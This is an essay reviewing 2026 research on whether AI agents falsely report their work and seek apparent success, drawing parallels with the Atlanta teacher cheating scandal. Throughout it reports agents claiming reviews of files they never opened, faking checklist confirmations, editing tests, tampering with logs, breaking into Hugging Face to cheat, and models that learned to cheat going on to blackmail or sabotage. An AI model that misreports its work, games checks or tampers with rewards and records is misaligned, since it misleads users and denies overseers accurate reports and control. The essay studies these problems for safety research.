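The large bonus gets the most work out of the teacher and more than doubles the test practice, but it is the worst choice for the students. A small bonus is best in this example, though a flat salary could be better if even a small bonus drew the teacher away from writing. The numbers are invented, and the argument for weak incentives depends on the first row, where the teacher does a reasonable amount of both kinds of work without a bonus. The argument would fail for someone who did nothing without a bonus.

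### Confidence without skill

People can also drift from the truth when they are trying to get it right. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had studied the errors of expert intuition, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein had studied its successes. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that experts can develop reliable intuition only if their surroundings contain regular patterns and they get enough good feedback to learn them. Firefighters and nurses often meet both conditions, while stock pickers and long-range political forecasters usually don't. The forecasters may still feel sure of themselves, but Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

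In one story, a doctor in the early twentieth century seemed to have a gift for spotting patients about to develop typhoid. The doctor felt their tongues without washing between patients, and so gave them the disease. The predictions kept coming true, which gave the doctor more reason to trust the method. The doctor was honest but had unknowingly corrupted the feedback, and more experience of the same kind would only have made things worse.

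### How far the comparison goes

The closest parallel with training is selection. A superintendent who replaces principals with low scores and keeps those with high ones will end up with more principals who report high scores, whether or not the scores are real. Nobody has to learn to cheat, just as training can make a false claim more common after it first appears by chance. The rising targets also have a counterpart in training. When each attempt is scored against the others in its group, an admitted failure falls further below average as more of the others falsely claim success.

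The human cases don't show whether a model that reports falsely intends to deceive. One teacher at Parks photographed the testing coordinator's office before altering answer sheets there, so that everything could be put back where it had been. That teacher plainly understood the deception. A model's false report may come from a similar plan or from a phrase that happened to earn a reward.

People also have more to lose. Darby and Karni argued that a seller who depends on returning customers has a reason to limit fraud, and a teacher caught cheating can lose a license or face prosecution. Georgia's governor had said that teachers who testified honestly should not face criminal charges, which probably helped investigators get so many confessions. An agent in training has no license or reputation to protect, so being caught affects what it learns only if developers build the consequences into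 its training.

Weak incentives also affect people and models differently. A teacher on a flat salary may still teach writing out of habit or care for the students, whereas a model that gets the same reward for every attempt keeps the behavior it started with. The nearest equivalent to a small bonus is light training, which helps only if the starting model already does the unmeasured part of the job well.

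People can also quit, as a nurse at a Phoenix clinic did in December 2013 after complaining about how staff treated veterans. Resignations like this can alert outsiders, but they also remove the people most likely to object. A model can't resign from its training, but its developers can record everything it does and run the same task with and without an audit. The investigators in Georgia could make that comparison only because one principal happened to change schools.

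Human institutions differ from training runs most in the number of trials. Atlanta's schools gave the test once a year, so a decade of cheating amounted to about ten rounds. That was enough because people could work out a trick in advance and teach it to each other. A training run can score hundreds of attempts in one round and continue for hundreds of rounds, so it has far more chances to find a weakness that no clerk or teacher would have noticed.

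## Do AI agents now report work they have not done?

A log can record every command an agent runs, so an agent's reports are easier to check than those of the schedulers in Phoenix. In 2026, several groups compared agents' reports with their logs and found that agents do report work they haven't done. The measured rate depends heavily on what the researchers count.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to review sets of files and checks which ones the agents opened. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checks the claims in reports from real programming work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Transluce, 2026) looks for the most serious cases in real sessions. *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (Gray Swan, 2026) measures cheating, whether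 or not the agent lies about it afterwards.

| Source | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Reviews that left files unread and misled the user about it | 54.6% of 1,140 test runs |
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with at least one false or unsupported claim | 37.2% of 435 real reports |
| Transluce | Sessions where the agent severely oversold its work | 1.8% of 4,788 public sessions |
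| Gray Swan | Test runs where the agent cheated | 0.8% for the best model |

### Reviews of files that nobody opened

Smyth and colleagues' test, OverclaimBench, has five tasks: turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief, checking a collection of mathematical proofs, auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing a set of infrastructure settings, and deciding whether a payments service is ready for release. Nothing is broken or missing, and all the files fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. The agent is also asked to explain how it scoped its review, so if it skipped some files, it has an obvious place to say so.

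The researchers ran twelve models 20 times on each task, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code. They counted a file as touched if the agent received at least one line that appeared in that file and nowhere else. An agent that searches every file for the word "password" and gets back one such line from a 300-line file therefore gets credit for the whole file. Seeing only the file's name earns no credit. Lines read by a subagent, a helper that the main agent starts to do part of the work, count too.

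Even by this lenient test, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9 percent of runs. A stricter test would have found more gaps, because agents read every unique line in only 19.3 percent of runs. In 17.8 percent of the runs in which they touched every file, they read less than half of the lines. If an agent saw at least one unique line from each file, the researchers did not count its claim to have read them all as false.

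A judge model then compared each report with a list of the untouched files. This was a much easier job than judging the work from the agent's account, because a program had already worked out what the agent had seen. Of the incomplete reviews, 80.4 percent were misleading, meaning that the agent either claimed to have read everything or left the gap out of its report. The models misled in different ways:

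| Model | Runs that touched every file | Incomplete: admitted the gap | Incomplete: left it out | Incomplete: claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41.0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 24.5% | 1.9% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 5.1% | 37.3% | 57.6% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
| All twelve models | 32.1% | 19.6% | 27.5% | 52.8% |

Grok-4.6 looks like the most honest of these models if only explicit claims count, but less honest than Claude Opus 5 if omissions also count. Each company's models also ran in that company's own software, with its own instructions and tools, so the table compares products as much as models.

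The researchers planted between one and four defects in each task. When an agent had seen all the lines needed to spot a defect, it reported the defect 83.2 percent of the time. Otherwise it almost never did. Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2 percent of the defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4 percent that agents missed when they touched every file. The false claim didn't cause those misses. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8 percent, partly because many admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to find. But a user who reads an admission knows that somebody still has to review the rest.

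In a separate experiment with six Claude and GPT models, agents touched every file in more runs when the instructions required them to hand parts of the review to subagents than when the instructions prohibited it. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share with misleading reports rose for the Claude models and stayed close to 100 percent for the GPT models.

The overall rates are high partly by design. Smyth and colleagues developed the tasks mostly by trying them on Claude Opus, and simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behavior. The 67.9 percent figure therefore applies to long, tedious reviews, and agents probably skip much less of an ordinary request.

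### What real reports get wrong

Yang and colleagues took one report from each of 435 sessions in SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions between programmers and coding agents. They compared each report's claims with the conversation and commands that came before it. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established, but not merely because it hadn't been tested. Of the 435 reports, 162 contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those had more than one.

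To work out what kinds of false claims agents make, the researchers studied a separate set of 339 claims that agents had either admitted were false or corrected after a user challenged them.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | "Done," when the change had gone to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | 14 items on a to-do list that had 10 |
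| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | A component blamed for silent audio without a test that isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | A healthy service cited as proof of a fix, while it still ran the old version |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100 percent because some claims belong to two categories. They cover only mistakes that users noticed and agents conceded, so subtler mistakes may be distributed differently.

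In one case of overstated success, a user reported that a program was failing because its database tables were missing. The agent added code to create the tables and said this ensured they would exist when the program needed them. The edit was real but had no effect, and the user got the same errors after restarting the program. When challenged, the agent found that its code discarded every instruction for creating a table because each one began with a comment. Users needed an average of 4.3 further messages to sort out cases like this.

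The researchers also built a detector that splits a report into claims and checks each one against the log, so a confident closing message should be less likely to mislead it. The detector caught 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60 percent when they simply asked the same model to look for them.

### Why one figure is 37 percent and another 2

Transluce, a research organization, also used SWE-chat but found severe overselling in only 1.8 percent of sessions. Because both studies used SWE-chat, differences between users are unlikely to explain the gap. Most of it probably comes from the studies' different thresholds for counting a case. Transluce was looking for signs of what Ryan Greenblatt calls apparent-success-seeking in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, and its headline figure leaves out the milder cases.

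Overselling counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. It was flagrant if, for example, the agent repeated a false claim after the user objected, or the agent's own reasoning contradicted the claim. Serious consequences included untested code going live after a false assurance from the agent. A judge model assessed each session using a long rubric. A second model then argued the agent's side in every severe case and could overturn the verdict. Transluce designed this procedure mainly to avoid false accusations, so it may have missed some severe cases.

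Two sessions from the rubric show the difference between severe and non-severe overselling. In the severe case, an agent had to interview a user about a software project, but its tool for asking questions returned an empty answer sixteen times. The agent made up the user's decisions and presented them as settled in a planning document. In the other case, an agent added a link to a website's menu and listed it under "Verified working," although the page was behind a login and the agent couldn't see it. This was overselling, but it wasn't severe, because the user could check the menu at a glance.

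Yang and colleagues would probably have counted both sessions. Transluce's rubric ignores a false statement if the agent plainly lacked the knowledge or ability to report accurately, so it excludes some errors that Yang and colleagues counted. The database repair probably wouldn't qualify as severe either, since the user discovered the problem on the next restart.

The studies also used different units. A session can contain several reports, and Transluce judged each session at its worst point, which should have raised its figure. If both studies' figures for SWE-chat are right, at most about one in twenty sessions with an unfaithful report is severe. I think this is plausible only as a rough estimate, because neither study measured it directly.

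The severe rate was just 0.1 percent among 3,627 of Transluce's own sessions. The models and the work differed, so the low rate doesn't show that Transluce's staff supervise agents better. SWE-chat is also biased, because it includes only developers who chose to share their logs from public projects.

### Harder tasks and tampered logs

*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, assesses the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR found a great deal of cheating on difficult tests. Rogero reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts on tasks from an early version of one test, MirrorCode, sometimes by trying to steal the grading rubric.

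According to URIBurner's automated summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, at least 16 percent of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. This rate excludes failed runs, so it isn't comparable with the other rates here. The summary also lists false reporting among the agents' weaknesses. On tasks where they couldn't improve step by step against a score, agents sometimes did an easier version of the job and overstated what they had done.

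The payoff comparison predicts that agents will cheat on hard tasks, because honest work earns less reward when it seldom succeeds. But agents are also more likely to get confused on hard tasks, so this pattern doesn't show why they misreport.

METR has also found evidence that agents tamper with their own records. In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on a test. According to Smyth and colleagues, some of those agents expected a scorer to read their logs and tried out ways to alter them. METR found clear evidence of faked commands in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 logs. This was an extreme case, but most of the rates above depend on accurate logs. Developers who want to rely on such measurements need software that records an agent's actions where the agent can't change them.

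### Do the newest models do better?

In early December 2026, news outlets reported that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than their rivals, based on figures from Gray Swan, an AI security company. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes Gray Swan's test as 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

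Gray Swan found cheating in 0.8 percent of runs with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1 percent with GPT-6.2 Sol and 8.0 percent with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The rate was 4.1 percent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). These figures measure only cheating, and a model can stop cheating on a test without becoming more honest about its work.

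The pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that Fable 5.2 had misdescribed some of its own solutions. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 had tied on Gray Swan's tests, but on a different set Fable cheated in about 10 percent of runs and Opus in about 30 percent. At first peralice suspected that the grader was wrong about some of Fable's runs, because Fable's descriptions of its solutions seemed innocent. But Fable had reported numbers that differed from those in its code by enough to change what the solution did. Its overall tendency to lie and overclaim seemed similar to that of Opus 5.5.

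Fable 5.2 also cheated less when it was told about the test. In one environment where it often took a shortcut, its cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent after peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark for agent behavior. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57 and 53 percent). This was a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If newer models can respond to such clues, low cheating rates in artificial tests are weaker evidence of how they behave in ordinary use.

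The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models appear to cheat rarely in some tests, but whether they report their own work honestly is much less certain. OverclaimBench tested their predecessors, so rerunning it on the new models would be a good first step.

### What else could explain false reports?

These studies observe finished agents, not their training. A false report that training had rewarded could look exactly like one with another cause.

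The simplest alternative explanation is that the agents made mistakes. The agent that repaired the database may have misread its own code, and many of the errors that Yang and colleagues counted could have arisen the same way. Mistakes explain the OverclaimBench results less well, because the agent's context includes a record of which files it opened. They also can't explain a session that Selena Zhang of Transluce describes, in which an agent had to convert a set of tests. The agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, but in its report to the user it marked the conversion as complete and didn't mention the removal.

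Smyth and colleagues found no trend within the Claude or GPT families for more capable models to mislead less when a review was incomplete. Such a trend would be expected if limited ability were the main cause. The evidence on cheating that Rogero reviews is mixed. Two of the studies found that more capable models generally cheat more, though each found an exception, and a third found that they cheat less.

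A better test of ability would be to ask the agent, straight after its report, to list the files it had opened. An agent that gives the right list had the information and left it out of its report. A wrong list would be harder to interpret, since the agent might be confused or knowingly repeating a false account. The UK's AI Security Institute ran into this problem when it tested five models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

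A related explanation is that agents may lose track of what they did in a long context. The files in OverclaimBench fitted in every model's context window, but a model can still lose track of what it did thousands of lines earlier. However, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material, and presumably had less to keep track of, claimed a full review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, which counts against this explanation. Researchers could test it by having a program add an up-to-date list of opened files to the context just before the agent writes its report. If false claims then nearly disappeared, forgetting would be the likely cause.

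Agents might also be imitating people. Language models first learn to write by predicting human text, and people who report that a job is finished seldom list the parts they skipped. A model could pick up that habit without being rewarded for it. Developers could test this by giving one model the same file reviews before and after reinforcement learning. The results would point to imitation unless false reports became much more common after the training. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison because companies don't usually release the earlier versions.

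Agents can also copy each other's cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still cheated. Of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem with no examples in view, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. This happened without further training. Imitation could matter a great deal for teams of agents, but it can't easily explain the OverclaimBench results, because each run took place in its own isolated environment.

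Some apparent cheating may come from unclear instructions. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's Astra model that a chess game would test "your ability." In all 20 games, Astra used a chess program on the computer and never mentioned this in its final report. Hoang then specified that "ability" meant the model's own knowledge and reasoning. In five further games, Astra never used the program, and it lost. If Astra had thought the program was allowed, its silence looks less like concealment, though a careful report would still have mentioned the program.

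Clearer instructions don't always work. Rogero reproduces results from METR's 2025 tests in which models cheated in 80 percent of attempts both with the original instructions and when told not to cheat, and in 95 percent when told to use only the methods the task's designer probably intended. Hoang's definition did work, but on a rule that could reasonably have meant two things. OverclaimBench's request to explain the scope of the review seems harder to misunderstand.

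Smyth and colleagues favor explanations that involve training and describe two. In the first, the verifier can't distinguish a real review from a convincing claim of one, so false claims earn rewards. In the second, the training tasks are so easy that the model always does the work it reports. The model may then learn to claim completion rather than to finish the work, and the difference goes unnoticed until the model is given a tedious job. Old training records could help distinguish these explanations, since only the first requires false reports to have earned rewards.

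Training could also explain why agents leave work unfinished without explaining why they hide it. Smyth and colleagues cite experiments in which training on short tasks led agents to stop too early. An agent that stops too early could still admit that it had stopped.

The most direct evidence about why agents make false reports comes from OpenAI. According to Smyth and colleagues, the company blamed false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. It responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, yet 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading. The training may have helped on impossible tasks but not on possible, tedious ones, or false reports may also have another cause.

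An experiment could separate these possibilities by training copies of one model on the same long reviews. One group would earn rewards for reports that looked complete, and the other only for reports that matched the log. If the first group then made more false claims on new tasks, while both groups remembered equally well which files they had opened, the reward would be the likely cause. If both groups made the same number of false claims, something other than the reward would have to explain them.

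## Does such training produce a habit or a goal of looking successful?

Even if that experiment showed that the reward was the cause, it wouldn't show what the model had learned. Suppose training has taught the repair agent to write "fixed and tested" at the end of every job, whether or not the program works. This could be a fixed habit of writing a phrase that once earned rewards, whatever the circumstances. The agent could instead be working out what its judge wants to see and writing "fixed and tested" as its best guess. Or it could be pursuing the reward itself and trying to satisfy the judge only to get it.

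While the judge stays the same, all of these agents send the same message. They should behave differently when something changes:

| What changes | Fixed habit | Pleasing the judge | Wanting the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user complains about false claims | Keeps making them | Stops, if it sees the user as its judge | Stops, if complaints affect the reward |
| The agent learns that graders now reward admitted failures | Keeps claiming success | Admits failures | Admits failures |
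| The agent finds a way to edit its own score | Ignores it | Ignores it, unless the judge would approve | Edits the score if it expects to get away with it |

The answer affects how developers can fix the problem. They can find a fixed habit and train it away, but an agent whose goal is to look successful may find a new way to trick each new judge.

### Greenblatt's mixture of drives

In an April 2026 essay for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, Ryan Greenblatt argued that such training produces something between a habit and a goal. The evidence came mostly from Greenblatt's own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on long, difficult jobs that the agents did unsupervised. In one job, Opus 4.5 was asked to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can switch between tasks instead of waiting for each to finish. It wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program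 using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still tested the old code, and the agent's report described the result as an "additive approach." When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

Greenblatt tried to keep agents from stopping early by giving them a checklist and letting them stop only after they typed a sentence confirming that they had completed it. Sometimes they typed the sentence without having completed the checklist. They also blamed time limits that didn't exist. These excuses often satisfied AI reviewers, but the agent usually went back to work when a person merely hinted that something was missing.

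Greenblatt calls this apparent-success-seeking and mainly blames training that graded hard-to-check work badly. Greenblatt thinks that much of the behavior, perhaps most, comes from a "kludge of motivations" that did well in training, rather than the single goal the name suggests. For example, an agent may tend to skip the parts of a job where failure would be obvious, and separately tend to avoid tests that might fail. Greenblatt compares these tendencies to subconscious drives and doesn't think the models are carrying out a plan or deliberately sabotaging the work.

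This is one person's experience with an unusual workload, and Greenblatt admits that some of the examples may show a lack of ability instead. Greenblatt put the chance at about 70 percent that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and at about 45 percent that they would be almost gone. Both figures are for jobs as hard for the new models as these were for Opus. Greenblatt thought similar problems would very likely persist on work so hard to check that human experts often disagree about it.

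The year ends in April 2027. So far, Anthropic has reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to falsely claim that it has completed a task. Greenblatt expected this for the more noticeable problems, but the evidence is weak because a fixed set of tests gets easier as models improve, while the misbehavior Greenblatt describes appears mostly at the limit of what a model can do. The finding by peralice that Fable 5.2 overclaims about as much as Opus 5.5 also suggests that the problem persists.

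### Are these just reflexes?

Some critics think that even the word "seeking" implies more purpose than the models have. Their best evidence is that the behavior continues after the user has clearly objected to it. A model can agree that the user hates exaggerated reports, explain why, and then write another one. A model trying to please the user would stop, and so would one trying to please a judge who cared about the user's satisfaction, because that judge could read the complaints too.

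The critics contrast this with the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test. Those agents had to combine several attacks and adapt to a system they hadn't seen before, behavior that a fixed habit could not have produced. An agent that had only learned one command for escaping its training environment would keep typing that command on computers where it had no effect.

If an agent keeps presenting its work as successful after a user complains, that is good evidence against a goal of pleasing the user, but weaker evidence against a goal of scoring well with the grader used in training. If that grader was a program that checked for a tidy list of completed items, an agent that wanted a high score from it would have no reason to care about the user's complaint.

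Greenblatt's checklist also fits poorly with a single fixed habit. When one excuse stopped working, the agents found others, and they treated people differently from AI reviewers. A large enough collection of habits could produce the same pattern, though, and would be hard to distinguish from a goal. As training becomes more varied, habits must respond to more details of the situation to succeed, which makes them look more like the pursuit of a goal.

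Both sides could also be right about different situations. A programming puzzle with tests and a visible score looks a lot like training, whereas a rambling conversation about how to design a program doesn't. A model might pursue the score in the first case and act from habit in the second. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same job twice, once with a score to maximize and once as an ordinary request. They would have to keep the job's length and the amount of supervision the same, because jobs with scores also tend to be long and unsupervised.

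### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A more direct test is to change what a model thinks its grader wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this by training models from OpenAI on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents that described the grader's preferences as established fact. The documents never showed a model acting on those preferences, so the models couldn't simply copy the behavior. Putting the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but models sometimes recognized that as a test and chose whatever they thought would make them look good.

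An early version of the experiment described only one party's preferences, which didn't work. Suppose a model reads that graders like a certain style of code and starts using it. It may want to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users probably like the style too. The researchers therefore made the parties disagree. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which graders preferred list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users preferred ordinary loops. A second copy got the reverse. The measure of interest is

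gap = share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when the user prefers them.

A positive gap means the model follows the grader. A model with a fixed style would have a gap of zero, whatever that style was.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. The grader-pleasing model, for example, had a gap of 81 percentage points between grader and user. But on the other three sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, which is plausible because the original model already favored the grader.

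They then tested four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 taken during reinforcement learning for ability, without safety training. The gap in the grader's favor, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew during training. The gaps between parties other than the grader changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to anything it read.

The most striking result came from a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but needed the tool to finish the job. One set of documents described graders as rewarding finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership as wanting honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences.

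| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when graders rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when graders rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after reading that graders rewarded finishing. It was therefore already dishonest, and the documents changed its behavior mainly when they made honesty look advantageous. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

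Training a model to cheat also made it more responsive to graders. Redwood Research had trained two models on programming problems that they learned to "solve" by editing the tests. After this training, the average gap in the grader's favor was 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, up from 33 in the original model, and 15 points in Kimi K2.5, up from 2. The documents concerned coding style and never mentioned editing tests, so at least gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something broader than how to edit tests.

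These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that training produces only fixed habits, but they don't show that the models pursue reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model could also seek approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself, and their method can't distinguish these motives. Neither can a probe like the one that still detected the right answer inside models whose honesty had fallen sharply, because a model that knows the truth could have any motive for hiding it.

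The results also come from one training run, mostly on short tasks, and the o3 snapshots weren't the released version. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in one setting and not in another. The exaggerated reports that Greenblatt describes could therefore still be a habit, even if the same model would follow a grader's wishes on a coding test.

Interest in graders doesn't seem to be confined to o3. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In training, suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward.

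### When cheating spreads

A model that learns to cheat on tests may also misbehave elsewhere, which a habit of cheating on tests should not by itself cause. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported training models on programming tasks with known loopholes. The models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior leads to much broader misconduct.

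In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found the same thing in a different model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and told it about some ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test could run. Within 24 training steps, the models that learned to cheat were doing so nearly every time. These models then did worse on tests of unrelated misconduct, while models that never learned to cheat did not. In one test, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect its misbehavior, and in another it could frame a colleague so that its own trading program would expand.

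The model seems to have learned from its own cheating that it was the sort of assistant that does bad things. That would explain this behavior better than a narrow habit or a desire to please the grader, because framing a colleague earns no reward on a programming test.

Inoculation prompting, the remedy that MacDiarmid and colleagues found most reliable, supports this reading. It means telling the model during training that the shortcut is allowed. One instruction that Jose and Stastny used included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." Their models still learned to cheat, but they scored about the same on the misconduct tests as models that hadn't. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that the remedy reduced misconduct by 75 to 90 percent. The same cheating earned the same rewards with and without the instruction, so what a model learns must depend partly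 on how it interprets the rewarded behavior.

However, Jose and Stastny cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable effect on the models it tested. Jose and Stastny tried to teach the lesson in advance by training a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model came to approve of reward hacking and defended that view in debates. But once it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had not been trained on the documents. Its scores on a combined measure of misconduct ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

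The o3 experiment also used invented documents to change beliefs. If beliefs created this way are shallow, a model that ignores them may still be a reward-seeker. But shallow beliefs don't easily explain why o3's behavior moved so far in opposite directions when the researchers swapped the documents. Jose and Stastny found that documents work better for creating a new association than for overturning an old one, and most models probably have no strong existing belief about which quotation marks graders prefer.

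### The limits of permission

Telling a model that cheating is allowed doesn't stop it from cheating. It might keep the repair agent's habit of false reports from growing into sabotage, but the false reports would continue. Greenblatt notes that such techniques haven't removed apparent-success-seeking in practice. They are also harder to use when companies train on real users' requests, because developers would have to add the permission after the model had already acted without it.

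The wider misconduct may also be hidden instead of gone. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on bad behavior, such as obvious lies, with an instruction that made it acceptable. The models behaved well on standard tests, but the misconduct returned when the test instructions resembled those from training, even if they were harmless or meant the opposite. A model trained with "you may cheat here" could therefore misbehave when told "you may not cheat here."

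Adding good examples had a similar weakness. When 20 percent of GPT-4o's training examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful answers, it gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. When the prompt also asked for the answer as Python code, the rate rose to 22.3 percent. Someone testing only the standard questions would have seen almost nothing wrong.

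These models learned by copying examples, whereas Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts. Dubiński and colleagues found less hidden misconduct when the examples came from the model itself or included reasoning, but some remained. Inoculation prompting is therefore probably worth using, as long as developers also test the model with prompts that resemble those used in training.

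Finding those prompts may be difficult, because their wording doesn't always identify them. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that best revive the suppressed behavior put the model in an internal state similar to the one the original permission produced. This similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than similarity between the texts did. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a version of the remedy that marks the permitted situation with an invented word. Every tested prompt containing the word increased misconduct, and negating the instruction or replacing the word with an English synonym often did too.

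### An agent that changes its own reward

An agent that wanted reward above all might go beyond fooling its judge and take control of the score. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) distinguishes reward gaming, which exploits a flaw in how the reward is calculated, from reward tampering, which changes the calculation. Writing "fixed and tested" about a broken program is gaming. The repair agent would be tampering if it rewrote the verifier to accept any message, manipulated the developers who correct it, or fed it a fake log.

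Everitt and Hutter draw diagrams of what affects what, and look for anything the agent can influence that in turn influences its reward. If it affects the reward only through the agent's later decisions, the agent only has a reason to get better information, for example by cleaning its camera. If it affects the reward in any other way, the agent has a reason to tamper with it, for example by gluing a picture in front of the camera so the task looks finished.

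Developers could guard the reward with passwords and encryption, but a capable enough agent might get past them. Everitt and Hutter would rather remove the motive. In their example, an agent moves objects in a simple game and earns

reward = diamonds in the goal area − rocks in the goal area.

Suppose an agent can either deliver two diamonds, or change the rule so that rocks count as diamonds and deliver five rocks. An agent that maximizes whatever reward it will receive chooses the rocks, for 5 points instead of 2. If the agent instead judges both plans by the present rule, the rocks are worth −5, so it delivers the diamonds. But an agent that cares only about the present rule may resist its developers' attempts to correct that rule. Everitt and Hutter therefore also look for designs that leave the agent with no reason to prevent corrections.

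All of this concerns an agent that is very good at maximizing its reward, and Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that real behavior also depends on factors such as the training data and chance. A more basic objection, which Højmark and colleagues credit to Turner (2022), is that training an agent with rewards needn't make it care about them. A model can reliably do what earns reward without having any concept of reward, and it may never see its score. In one experiment that Højmark and colleagues cite, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead, so the reward had shaped its behavior without making either the coin or the reward its aim.

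This objection is right that training doesn't have to make reward the model's goal, but it doesn't show that training can't do so. Language models' training data includes a lot of text about how developers train and grade models, so they can form an idea of a grader without ever seeing a score. Guessing what a grader will reward also works on many different tasks, whereas a habit like running to the right works on only a few, so training may reinforce such guesses once a model starts to make them. The late o3 snapshot seems to have at least started making them, although using the quotation marks a grader prefers is far from seizing control of the reward.

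Even tampering wouldn't prove that an agent wants reward. The two models that Redwood Research trained to cheat edited the tests that determined their scores, which is tampering by Everitt and Hutter's definition. But they could have learned to do this by trial and error, as the boat agent learned to circle its lagoon. A more informative experiment would be to convince such a model that the tests no longer affect its score. If it kept editing them, the editing would look like a habit. If it stopped, its goal was probably the score.
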